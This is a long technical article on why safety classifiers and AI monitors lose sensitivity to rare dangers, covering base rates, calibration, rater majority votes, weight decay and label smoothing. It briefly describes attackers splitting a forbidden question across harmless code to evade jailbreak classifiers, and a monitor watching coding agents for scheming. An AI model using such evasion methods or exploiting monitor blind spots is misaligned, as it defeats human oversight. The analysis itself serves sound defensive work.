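# Average Accuracy and Rare-Case Sensitivity in Safety Classifiers and Monitors

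## How detectors err when the danger is rare

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, run automated checks on what people ask the models and what the models produce. A safety classifier sorts prompts or replies into harmful and harmless. A monitor follows a stream of activity, such as the commands an AI agent issues while writing software, and picks out steps that need a closer look. Websites use similar tools against abusive posts, and computer security researchers have worked on them since about 1980. All of these are detectors, meaning classifiers or monitors that give each item a danger score and flag the item if its score passes a threshold.

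Nearly everything a detector checks is harmless. Standard methods for improving its average performance include regularization (training methods that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely), averaging many scores into one, and requiring several judges to agree before raising an alarm. These methods suppress noise, but a danger that appears once in a hundred thousand items, or in one sentence of a long document, can look a lot like noise, so they may suppress it too.

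### From a score to a decision

A detector first uses a model to turn an item, such as a prompt, a whole exchange or a day's log, into a number. The number may be a probability p between 0 and 1, or its log-odds (logit), ln(p/(1 − p)). The detector then compares the number with a threshold and flags the item if the number is higher. Depending on the operator, a flag may block the reply, send the item to a human reviewer or start a second, more careful check.

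People choose the threshold score above which a classifier raises an alarm, and they often choose it by counting alarms. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They set the threshold for several of their classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial run.

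A positive is an item that is actually dangerous, and the base rate is the share of all items that are positives. Recall, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of dangerous items that the detector flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are dangerous. A change in the base rate alone does not change recall, which is calculated only from dangerous items, or the false-alarm rate, which is calculated only from harmless ones, but it does affect precision, which is calculated from both.

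Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Detector A has 60% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Detector B has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A third detector never flags anything.

| | Dangerous items caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 60 | 40 | about 1,000 | 5.7% | 99.990% |
| Detector B | 90 | 10 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 99.900% |
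| Never flags | 0 | 100 | 0 | undefined | 99.999% |

The three detectors' ranking by accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, is the reverse of their ranking by recall. The useless detector comes first because it makes only 100 errors a day. Detector B makes about 10,010, nearly all of them false alarms.

Choosing between A and B is harder. B catches 30 more dangerous exchanges but raises 9,000 more false alarms, or 300 for each extra catch. Whether B is the better choice depends on how bad a miss is and on the alarm budget, the largest false-alarm rate or number of alarms that the operator can accept. These figures don't show that either model is better, because A and B could be the same model at two thresholds. Comparing models requires measuring their recall at the same false-alarm rate.

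The example's base rate of 1 in 100,000 is invented but not extreme. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages in the company's chatbot show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking, which are 10 and 50 times the example's rate. Nobody knows the rate for other dangers. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, a monitor that OpenAI runs on its own coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for behavior such as coherent scheming by the AI. That could mean that there were no such cases or that the monitor missed them. The monitor did flag everything that employees had separately reported, which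 is some evidence of good recall, at least for misbehavior obvious enough for a person to notice.

### The base-rate fallacy

Most people who hear that a test is 99% accurate expect a positive result to be right about 99% of the time. This mistake, called the base-rate fallacy, comes from ignoring how common the condition being tested for is. Axelsson (1999) applied the point to detecting break-ins from computer logs in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and published a longer version in 2000 as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

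Axelsson starts with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people test positive too. A person with a positive result therefore has a chance of about 1% of being sick. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f, Bayes' theorem gives

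precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, 1 − b is almost 1, so half of the alarms are real only if the false-alarm rate f is about as small as b × r. For Detector B, f would have to be 0.0009%, less than a hundredth of its actual rate.

In Axelsson's example, a small computer installation produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions each day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real. If recall drops to 70%, 58% are still real. If instead the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system far more than its ability to recognize an attack does.

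That conclusion depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson imagined one security officer with other duties, and assumed that such a person would put up with about half the alarms being false, but not many more. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and mills, where operators lose faith in a bad alarm even sooner. Where checking an alarm takes little effort and a miss could be catastrophic, 1% precision may be tolerable. OpenAI accepts a similar tradeoff when detecting users in distress, because it can't get useful recall without some false positives.

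When danger is rare, an item that the detector doesn't flag is almost certainly harmless, whatever the detector's recall. Even the detector that never flags anything is right 99.999% of the time in the example. An operator will therefore notice a flood of false alarms at once, but may not notice for a long time that a detector is missing most of the danger.

Recent moderation tools can have low precision on ordinary traffic. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran several safety classifiers on 3,000 randomly chosen Polish prompts and had people check each flagged text against the classifier's own definition of harm. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged 9.3% of the prompts, and only 13.6% of its alarms were real. The smaller of the team's own two models wrongly flagged 0.63%, and 77.7% of its alarms were real. These figures don't measure misses, because the annotators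 looked only at texts that at least one classifier had flagged. Harm was also fairly common in this sample, at roughly 2% by the definition the team's models use. In the example of 10 million exchanges a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.63% would produce 63,000 false alarms a day for at most 100 real ones.

Test sets hide this because their makers fill them with harmful material. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on another Polish classifier, uses one test set that is 43.7% harmful and another that is entirely harmful. It warns that a detector that flags freely can score well on these sets and still fall to single-digit precision on real traffic. Tests on harmless prompts alone have a different weakness, which is that a false alarm rate can look small and still mean many false alarms. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents false alarms on fewer than 1.5% of benign prompts, averaged over seven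 benchmarks, as a strength of its detector. At 1.5%, the example service would get 150,000 false alarms a day. The rate also varies widely across benchmarks, from zero on computer code to between 2.9% and 6.1% on Alpaca, a set of general instructions.

### Calibration and ranking

Many detectors give a probability that an item is dangerous. Such a detector is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that P(dangerous | score = s) = s for every score s it gives. For example, one in five of the items it scores at 0.2 is dangerous. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) describes this as classwise calibration and distinguishes it from a more common test, which looks only at the probability of the most likely class. When the danger is rare, the most likely class is nearly always "harmless", so the common test mostly measures how well the detector recognizes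 harmless items.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it for a detector, one sorts the items into bins by their stated probability, for instance ten bins of equal width. For each bin, let n be the number of items in it, p their average stated probability and d the fraction of them that are dangerous. With N items in all,

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |d − p|

where the sum runs over the bins. Zero is a perfect score.

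A detector that gives each of the 10 million exchanges a 0.00001 probability of being dangerous is perfectly calibrated but cannot detect anything. All the exchanges fall in one bin, where the average stated probability equals the fraction that are dangerous (100 in 10 million), so the ECE is zero. Because every exchange gets the same probability, a threshold below 0.00001 flags all of them and any other threshold flags none.

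It lacks ranking, the ability to score dangerous items above harmless ones. A detector can also rank well but be badly calibrated. One that gave every dangerous exchange 0.4 and every harmless one 0.3 would have an ECE of about 0.3, which is very poor, yet with a threshold of 0.35 it would catch all 100 dangerous exchanges with no false alarms. An operator who has to pick out dangerous items needs ranking first. Calibration then makes the scores usable as probabilities, for example when weighing the harm of a miss against the effort of a review.

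A low ECE is especially weak evidence when positives are scarce, because the formula weights each bin by the number of items in it. A detector that gives every exchange a probability of exactly zero is as wrong as possible about all 100 dangerous ones, yet its ECE is only 0.00001. With ten equal bins, stated probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.09 also fall into the same bin, though the second is 9,000 times the first. Xenopoulos and colleagues point out that overconfident and underconfident scores within a bin can cancel, so the bin shows no error.

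### Three senses of "rare"

So far "rare" has meant a low base rate, where few of the items are dangerous. The word has two other senses, and a detector that handles one kind of rarity can fail on another.

One kind of danger may be rare even among the dangerous exchanges. Suppose 95 of the 100 are familiar requests for help with fraud and 5 concern an unusual route to a toxin. Detector B could catch 90 of the fraud cases and none of the toxin cases and still have 90% recall. Axelsson conceded that treating all intrusions as one class ignored such differences, and the best evidence available at the time suggests they were large. In an evaluation for DARPA, the research agency of the US military, detection rates ranged from about 20% to about 90% and fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems.

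Averaging over different kinds of positives can also understate how well a detector catches the most important ones. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Anthropic's model Claude assess each of its own conversations for misuse. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, but 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier supplied the list of positives, so neither figure would drop if Claude missed a kind of misuse that this classifier also misses.

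In the third sense, danger is rare within a single item. An exchange may run to thousands of words with the danger in one line. Cunningham and colleagues found attackers who split a forbidden question into pieces and scattered them through harmless computer code for the model to put back together. The training labels applied to whole exchanges and didn't mark which words were harmful. A brief spike in the scores may be the only sign of an attack, but it may also be an accident. To keep one word fragment with an extremely high score from getting a harmless exchange flagged, the researchers averaged scores over neighboring fragments.

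In both senses, how rare something is depends on what counts as one item. Axelsson used ten log records as the unit and admitted that different intrusions would need different units. For chatbots, OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week.

A method that improves average performance can reduce recall on rare cases, and a broad test can miss the loss, as a revision of the Polish classifier shows. The first version had overreacted to texts about crime, so Wróbel and colleagues corrected the threshold for that category. On random prompts, the smaller model's wrong flags fell from 1.20% to 0.63%. In versions of the model trained on less data, recall on a broad test set barely changed, from 81.3% to 80.8%, but fewer than 5% of the texts in that set concerned crime. On a separate set of 520 toxic prompts,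 505 of them about crime, recall dropped from 70.2% to 55.7%. The team knowingly accepted this loss, reasoning that too many false alarms drive users to switch safety features off.

Averaging can also improve detection. If it removes random variation from the scores of harmless items, fewer of them exceed the threshold. The operator can then lower the threshold without raising more alarms than before, and catch dangers that used to score below it. The outcome depends on whether a method removes more of the noise in harmless items or more of the signal in dangerous ones. Operators can distinguish these cases by measuring tail sensitivity, which is recall on rare or unusual kinds of danger at a false-alarm rate low enough for real use, but not by measuring overall accuracy.

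## Labelling the data: what majority votes remove

Most detectors learn from examples that people have marked as harmful or harmless. One person's judgment is unreliable, so dataset makers usually ask several raters about each item and combine their answers into one training label. If only one rater recognizes a danger, this step can remove it from the labels before any model is trained.

### From several votes to one label

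Suppose n raters judge an item and k of them flag it. A majority vote labels the item "harmful" if k is more than half of n. The mean score is k/n. A cut-off rule labels the item "harmful" if k/n reaches a chosen share. The lowest useful cut-off is 1/n, which is an any-rater rule because a single flag is enough.

Datasets combine raters' labels in different ways. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) compared three collections of offensive text. HateXplain and the Social Bias Inference Corpus use the majority label, while Jigsaw keeps the share of raters who called a comment toxic.

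Suppose a message contains a coded threat and only one of five raters knows the code. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) studied similar codes in political speech, which mean one thing to the public and another to a small in-group, such as "cosmopolitan" used to mean "Jewish". They found that hateful text written this way gets past toxicity detectors.

| Rule | Label for the coded threat | What the rule discards |
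|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless | The flag, and how close the vote was |
| Mean score | 0.2 | Which rater flagged it |
| Any rater | Harmful | The fact that four raters saw nothing wrong |

Using the mean of the raters' labels postpones the decision until someone sets a threshold. If one rater in five flags a threat, its label is 0.2. The usual training loss for that label is −0.2 ln(p) − 0.8 ln(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability, and this is smallest at p = 0.2. A model that learns the label perfectly will therefore score similar threats at 0.2 and miss them at a threshold of 0.5. A threshold below 0.2 would catch them, but it would also flag everything that one rater in five tends to flag by mistake.

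### When the majority is right

Majority voting exists to remove mistakes of that sort. Suppose five raters work independently, and each wrongly flags 5% of harmless items. Each recognizes 90% of obvious dangers but only 20% of coded ones. The binomial distribution then gives the share of each kind of item that ends up with the label "harmful":

| Flags required | Harmless items | Obvious dangers | Coded dangers |
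|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | over 99.9% | 67.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | over 99.9% | 26.3% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 0.12% | 99.1% | 5.8% |

The majority rule works very well for obvious dangers, removing nearly all the careless flags and losing less than 1% of the positives. But it loses 94% of coded dangers, and adding raters makes this worse. A majority vote among three raters would catch 10% of the coded dangers, while a vote among eleven would catch about 1%. Voting helps when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong about the item and the raters' mistakes are independent. Coded dangers fail the first condition when most people don't know the code.

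Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested majority votes against a better reference than another vote. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic eye disease separately, then discussed them until they agreed. Individual specialists had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the agreed grades classed as moderate or worse. Their majority vote caught 88.1%, more than any one specialist, but missed the other 11.9%, which the group recognised only after discussion.

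The majority grades also hid an improvement in the model. The team gave it sharper images, in which tiny lesions are easier to see. Scored against the majority grades, the model barely improved at detecting mild or worse disease, but against the agreed grades, its area under the ROC curve (a ranking score where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.952 to 0.984.

### Different values and different knowledge

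Two people who both understand a post may disagree about it because they draw the line between rude and hateful in different places. They may also disagree because one of them knows a slang term or a laboratory technique that the other doesn't. Only in the second case does a lone rater know something the others don't. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to tell the two cases apart in principle. Giving raters more context, time or expertise reduces disagreements caused by ignorance but not those caused by opinion.

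A lone flag often comes from a rater misunderstanding the task or from unclear instructions. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) analyzed 350 chatbot conversations, all rated by the same 123 people. The raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some consistently flagged conversations in which the user had been offensive and the chatbot had answered safely. Others flagged replies that changed the subject, which the instructions neither allowed nor forbade. A majority vote is a reasonable remedy for the first problem, but the second calls for clearer instructions.

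Untrained raters may call more posts hateful than experts do, because they tend to look for keywords, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021).

Threats among gang members are a better match for the coded message. For *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018), Blandfort, Patton and colleagues collected 1,851 tweets from young people in Chicago who mentioned gang ties. Two social work students and two people from neighborhoods like those of the users labelled each tweet, with an extra vote if the students disagreed. At least one rater saw aggression (including insults and threats) in 457 tweets, but a majority saw it in only 185 of them, or 40%. For grief or loss, a majority agreed on 78% of the tweets that at least one rater had flagged. These counts can't show how many of the other 272 tweets flagged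 for aggression were real threats that only some raters understood.

Majority, mean and any-rater labels all leave out who raised each flag, which can matter more than how many people flagged the item. In the five-rater example, 41% of coded dangers and 20% of harmless items get exactly one flag, so a single anonymous flag only doubles the odds of danger. If 1 item in 1,000 is a coded danger, that flag raises the chance to about 1 in 500. But if the flag comes from a specialist who recognizes 90% of coded dangers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, it multiplies the odds by 90 and raises the chance to about 1 in 12. Four other raters who can't read the code hardly lower that chance by not flagging the item.

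Raters of AI agents can disagree just as much. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people judged whether agents had followed a written policy. They agreed on 74% of episodes, but kappa was only 0.31, because both marked most episodes as compliant and would have agreed on about 63% by chance. This effect is stronger when dangers are rare, since two raters who never flag anything agree perfectly. Some tasks are much clearer. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three raters labelled the actions of computer-using agents and reached 0.84 on a version of kappa for several raters, which left few disagreements for a majority vote to resolve.

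### Learning from each rater

One way to keep minority judgments is to train on every rater's labels and postpone the vote until test time. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this with 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had checked for hate speech. Their model shared most of its layers across raters but had a separate output, or head, to predict each rater's label, and the majority of these predictions determined the final label.

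Compared with a model trained on majority labels, this model raised the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 57.3 to 59.5. Precision rose from 49.5% to 59.0%, but recall fell from 68.8% to 60.0%. With roughly 2,600 hateful posts and 25,000 others in the corpus, these figures imply that the false-alarm rate fell from about 7% to about 4%. Because the two models had different false-alarm rates, their F1 scores don't show which one ranks hateful posts better. Both were also scored against the majority label, so a head that had correctly learned a flag raised by a minority of annotators could only lower the score.

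For rare dangers, the disagreement among the heads may be more useful than their majority vote. If a share s of the heads flags a post, s(1 − s) measures how divided they are, with a maximum of 0.25. It averaged 0.040 for posts that the model correctly passed and 0.141 for hateful posts that it missed. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest flagging posts that the heads narrowly pass. For example, every rater called a post hateful for declaring it fine to be a Nazi, but only 44% of the heads flagged it. A cut-off of 40% would have caught it. But nearly all the heads passed some of the other hateful posts, and a lower cut-off can't catch those without also flagging many harmless posts.

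Later researchers extended the idea. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a model that predicts how members of the group a text targets would rate it. The model did this 22% better than one that didn't account for individual raters. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which the three best systems first predicted each rater's ratings, then derived the overall distribution from them. But the tasks were ones such as spotting irony and paraphrase, and every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, an advantage that a company hiring new raters wouldn't have.

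A separate head for each rater learns little when the rater has labelled only a few posts. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, therefore grouped raters who tended to agree and trained one head per group. On 13 hate speech datasets, the average F1 score across classes rose from 61.2 with majority labels to 73.9 with the grouped heads. The target was again the majority label. Rare classes remained difficult to detect, including hateful posts in the Yorùbá data, which made up only 5% of that dataset.

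### Disagreement over hate and offense

The least encouraging results for these methods come from HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal" by three raters. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained three versions of BERT, an older and fairly small language model. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from the distribution of votes, so that a two-to-one split became 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output head for each of 106 raters and averaged the heads' probabilities.

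Raters had disagreed about 950 of the test posts. In 405 of these, or 42.6%, the split was purely between "hate speech" and "offensive".

| | Majority labels | Vote distribution | One head per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy where raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on hate/offensive splits | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on those splits | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

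Neither alternative closed the gap between agreed and contested posts, and separate heads widened it from 22 to 28 percentage points. On contested posts, all three models' predictions matched the majority label about 70% of the time and a minority rater's label about 30%. The 70% is higher than the accuracy on contested posts, probably because it leaves out predictions that matched no rater. Averaging the heads may have removed minority views that some of them had learned, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. The third model did become less confident when it was wrong, which could help an operator choose posts for human review.

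Part of this gap would exist with any training method. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. Among trios that split two to one, the majority label would be "hateful" 60% of the time. Even a model that estimated the true proportions exactly could match the majority label only 60% of the time, which is about the accuracy of the first two models on the hate/offensive splits. The low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the models learned something harmful, but good evidence that three votes don't reliably determine the label for such posts.

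Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the splits. Raters also highlighted the words that led them to their label, and the researchers measured the overlap between each pair of raters as the number of words both highlighted divided by the number either highlighted. Among pairs who chose different labels on the hate/offensive posts, 58.2% had an overlap above one half, and some highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who disagreed and 0.568 for pairs who agreed, a difference that chance could easily produce. If raters had disagreed because some of them misread the post, the highlights of pairs who disagreed should have overlapped less.

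The most natural explanation is that raters saw the same evidence but set different thresholds, although three raters per post are too few to rule out noise. A rater who recognizes a code would probably highlight a word that the others ignore, so these splits look more like differences in values than expertise lost in the vote. They also matter less to a detector that flags both hateful and offensive posts, because every rater considered those 405 posts at least offensive. The important splits for such a detector are the other 545, where at least one rater chose "normal".

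### What the alternatives cost

If the same five raters label 100,000 items, of which 100 are coded dangers, a majority vote marks about 6 of the dangers and 116 harmless items as harmful. Lowering the cut-off to two flags raises these numbers to 26 dangers and about 2,260 harmless items, or roughly 100 extra false labels for each extra danger found. With a cut-off of one flag, the numbers are 67 and 22,600.

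Not every false label causes a false alarm. Careless clicks follow no pattern, so a model mostly can't learn to repeat them. It can learn a consistent mistake, such as flagging every mention of a weapon, and will then raise false alarms on similar harmless items. Because only some false labels have this effect, there is a reason to keep the lower cut-off for severe harms, where a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary review. Some dataset makers already favour the harmful label in close calls. In several of the African-language datasets that Belay and colleagues used, when annotators split two-two and one side chose "hate", the final label was "hate".

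Keeping the whole distribution of votes lets the operator choose the threshold after training and set it differently for each kind of harm. A low threshold still brings in the same doubtful items, however, and the approach works only if the model learns the distribution well. In HateXplain, training on the vote distribution made no significant difference to accuracy on contested posts.

Expert review takes more labor but produces much more accurate labels. Suppose a specialist checks every item with at least one flag, recognizes all the coded dangers and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless items. This yields 67 correctly labelled dangers and about 226 false labels, both far better than under the two-flag rule. But the specialist has to read more than 22,000 items, so a team may need to limit the review to topics where a miss would be severe. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media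 Using Context* (2018) describes another set of tweets from the Chicago network, for which researchers sent split labels to a group that included young people from the area.

Experts can also filter out hard cases if they must all agree. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists write 542 prompts to test whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions. They included a prompt only after three rounds of review had reached consensus. This makes the labels trustworthy, but it might keep out a danger that only one specialist recognizes. Reviewing only flagged items misses dangers too. In the five-rater example, a third of the coded dangers get no flags, so the specialist never sees them.

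## Training: how regularization and rebalancing affect rare cases

A flexible model can memorize its training examples, including their accidental features and wrong labels, and then perform poorly on new ones. Developers use regularization to limit this memorization. They may also rebalance the examples so that the model trains on more of the rare class. Both choices affect how strongly a detector responds to a kind of danger with only a few training examples.

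### Why a penalty falls hardest on rare patterns

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Weight decay, a very common form of regularization, penalizes large weights, so that training minimizes

average loss + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average loss runs over all training items, so a pattern counts in proportion to how often it occurs. The penalty on a weight depends only on the weight's size.

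Suppose a detector has two features. Feature A, a stock phrase from fraud schemes, appears in 1 training item in 100. Feature B, the name of an unusual reagent, appears in 1 in 100,000. Every item with either feature is dangerous, no item has both, and all other items are harmless. An item's score is the weight w of the feature it contains, or zero if it contains neither. The loss is the squared difference between the score and the right answer, which is 1 for dangerous items and 0 for harmless ones. A feature with frequency f then adds f(1 − w)² to the average loss and λw² to the penalty, and the total is smallest at

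w = f / (f + λ)

With λ = 0.0001, feature A gets a weight of 0.99 and feature B a weight of 0.09, although both are perfect signs of danger. Raising B's weight from 0 to 1 would reduce average loss by 0.00001 but increase the penalty by 0.0001, ten times as much. At a threshold of 0.5, this detector catches every item with A but misses every item with B.

A lower threshold would not fully solve the problem, because the scores of harmless items vary around zero and some would cross it. Suppose that all scores vary around their expected values in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. To hold the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, the operator has to set the threshold at 3.09σ.

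| | Expected score with feature B | σ | Recall on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Penalty, moderate noise reduction | 0.09 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Penalty, large noise reduction | 0.09 | 0.02 | 93% |

The penalty also shrinks the weights of words that appeared in dangerous items by accident, which reduces noise. It cuts B's score by a factor of 11, so it raises recall on B only if it cuts the noise by a larger factor. Words that signal a rare danger and words that rarely appear in dangerous items by accident both have a small f, so the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

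*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) similarly warns that regularization tends to discard information about small subgroups of people. In Adult, a widely used dataset of personal records, 37% of non-white people but only 9% of white people belong to groups of 25 or fewer.

### Weight decay and rare words

Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, measured this effect in language models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained the models to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in film reviews, then calculated the loss in two ways. The ordinary average counts every token in the text equally, so common tokens dominate it. The token-balanced loss first averages over the occurrences of each distinct token, then averages those results, so a token that occurs twice counts as much as one that occurs 50,000 times.

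| Weight decay λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.068 |
| Token-balanced loss | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.090 | 0.163 |
| Accuracy | 98.80% | 98.78% | 98.78% | 98.76% | 98.71% |

Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.5 increased the average loss by 10%, which a developer might easily overlook, and the balanced loss by 36%. At 1.0, the increases were 33% and 147%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the models still ranked the right token first almost every time but gave it a lower probability. A lower probability can matter more for a detector, because the detector misses a target item if its score falls below the threshold.

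The experiment's results may not carry over to safety detectors. The losses were measured on training data that the models had nearly memorized, so they don't show what would happen on new text. A weight decay of 1.0 is also strong, and at 0.1, a common setting for language models, the balanced loss rose only slightly. Finally, a rare danger may share features with common ones, and what a detector learned about those could help it recognize the rare one, while a language model has to distinguish a rare token from 32,000 others.

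Pinto and colleagues cite theoretical work on classifiers with many classes, which found that under severe imbalance the output weights of the rare classes can merge until the model can't distinguish those classes. The theorists named this "minority collapse". Detectors with a separate output for each kind of harm are a closer match to the classifiers in that work.

Rare classes can be treated unfairly even when weight decay is off. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, traces a second cause to Adam, the usual procedure for updating a model's weights. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of how large recent updates have been. When a rare token appears, it produces a large update that raises its predicted probability, but this update also increases the estimate, so Adam shrinks the update. Until the token appears again, small updates lower its probability,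 and Adam divides them by smaller and smaller numbers as the estimate falls. The predicted probability therefore settles below the token's true frequency.

Kar proves this for RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam, when the token appears at regular intervals. Let N be the number of training steps between appearances and β the setting that controls how slowly the estimate fades. With κ = N(1 − β), the ratio of predicted probability to true frequency is approximately

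κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

which is 0.77 at κ = 1 and 0.22 at κ = 5. Suppose a kind of danger has its own output class and makes up 1 in 100,000 training examples. With 1,000 examples per step it appears about every 100 steps, and a β of 0.95 then gives κ = 5. In Kar's simulations with randomly timed appearances, the bias near κ = 5 was much worse, with a predicted probability of about 3% of the true frequency. Larger batches reduce the bias but a lower learning rate doesn't, and plain gradient descent, which skips the division, avoids it. Kar studied token frequencies, not detectors. The bias also can't fully explain the results of Pinto and colleagues, who used the same optimizer at every level of decay.

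Early stopping and differential privacy can have similar effects. Early stopping ends training when the average loss on held-out examples stops improving. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that models learn rare tokens much later than common ones, so a stopping rule based on the average may end training before the model has learned them. Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can influence a model, so it may also suppress what the model learns about a danger that appears in only three examples. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) finds that differential privacy can severely degrade results for underrepresented groups.

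### Label smoothing and confident mistakes

Label smoothing changes the labels instead of penalizing weights. With K classes and a strength α, the target for the correct class falls from 1 to 1 − α + α/K, and the target for every other class rises from 0 to α/K. If y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss for one item is

−Σ ((1 − α)y + α/K) ln p

where the sum runs over the classes and p is the predicted probability of each. For a detector with two classes and α = 0.1, the targets become 0.95 and 0.05. Smoothing discourages overconfidence and often improves both accuracy and calibration.

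It can also make a model's confidence less useful for predicting its mistakes. Researchers study this in selective classification, where a model answers only when confident enough and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the item to a person. Coverage is the share of items it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. An operator who never looks at unflagged items also relies on the model's confidence to reveal its mistakes, because a dangerous item that scores very low is a confident mistake.

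Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained image classifiers that differed only in the amount of label smoothing. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, smoothing slightly reduced errors when the models had to answer every time. But when the models could decline to answer, and no more than 1% of the answers they gave could be wrong, every smoothed model had to decline almost every image, because even its most confident answers were wrong too often.

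A perfectly fitted model wouldn't have this problem, since smoothing would lower its confidence everywhere without changing the order. Real models fit some examples better than others. Xia and colleagues compared the gradients of the smoothed and ordinary losses, meaning the direction and strength with which each loss pushes on the logits. Smoothing adds a downward push on the predicted class's logit of

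α × (1 − P(error) − 1/K)

where P(error) is the true chance that the prediction is wrong. Take two predictions with the same stated confidence, one with a 99% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the extra push is 0.099 on the first and 0.040 on the second. Smoothing therefore lowers the model's confidence most where the confidence was justified.

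Label smoothing did the most harm on images unlike the training data. Xia and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same kinds of objects. The models had not trained on sketches. The researchers then accepted the most confident tenth of the predictions, which was 9,088. Without smoothing, 168 of these were wrong. With α = 0.1 the number rose to 470, and with α = 0.3 to 905, of which 647 were sketches. Unusual kinds of danger are also likely to look unlike a safety classifier's training data.

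The effect seems weaker in simple two-class problems. On two small tables of bank and shopping data, smoothing worsened the ranking by less, but the models made too few errors for a precise estimate. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that smoothing had almost no effect on a different measure, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and disagreement among annotators. The correlation was 0.487 without smoothing and between 0.446 and 0.489 with it. That doesn't contradict Xia and colleagues, because annotators can disagree about an item that the model gets right.

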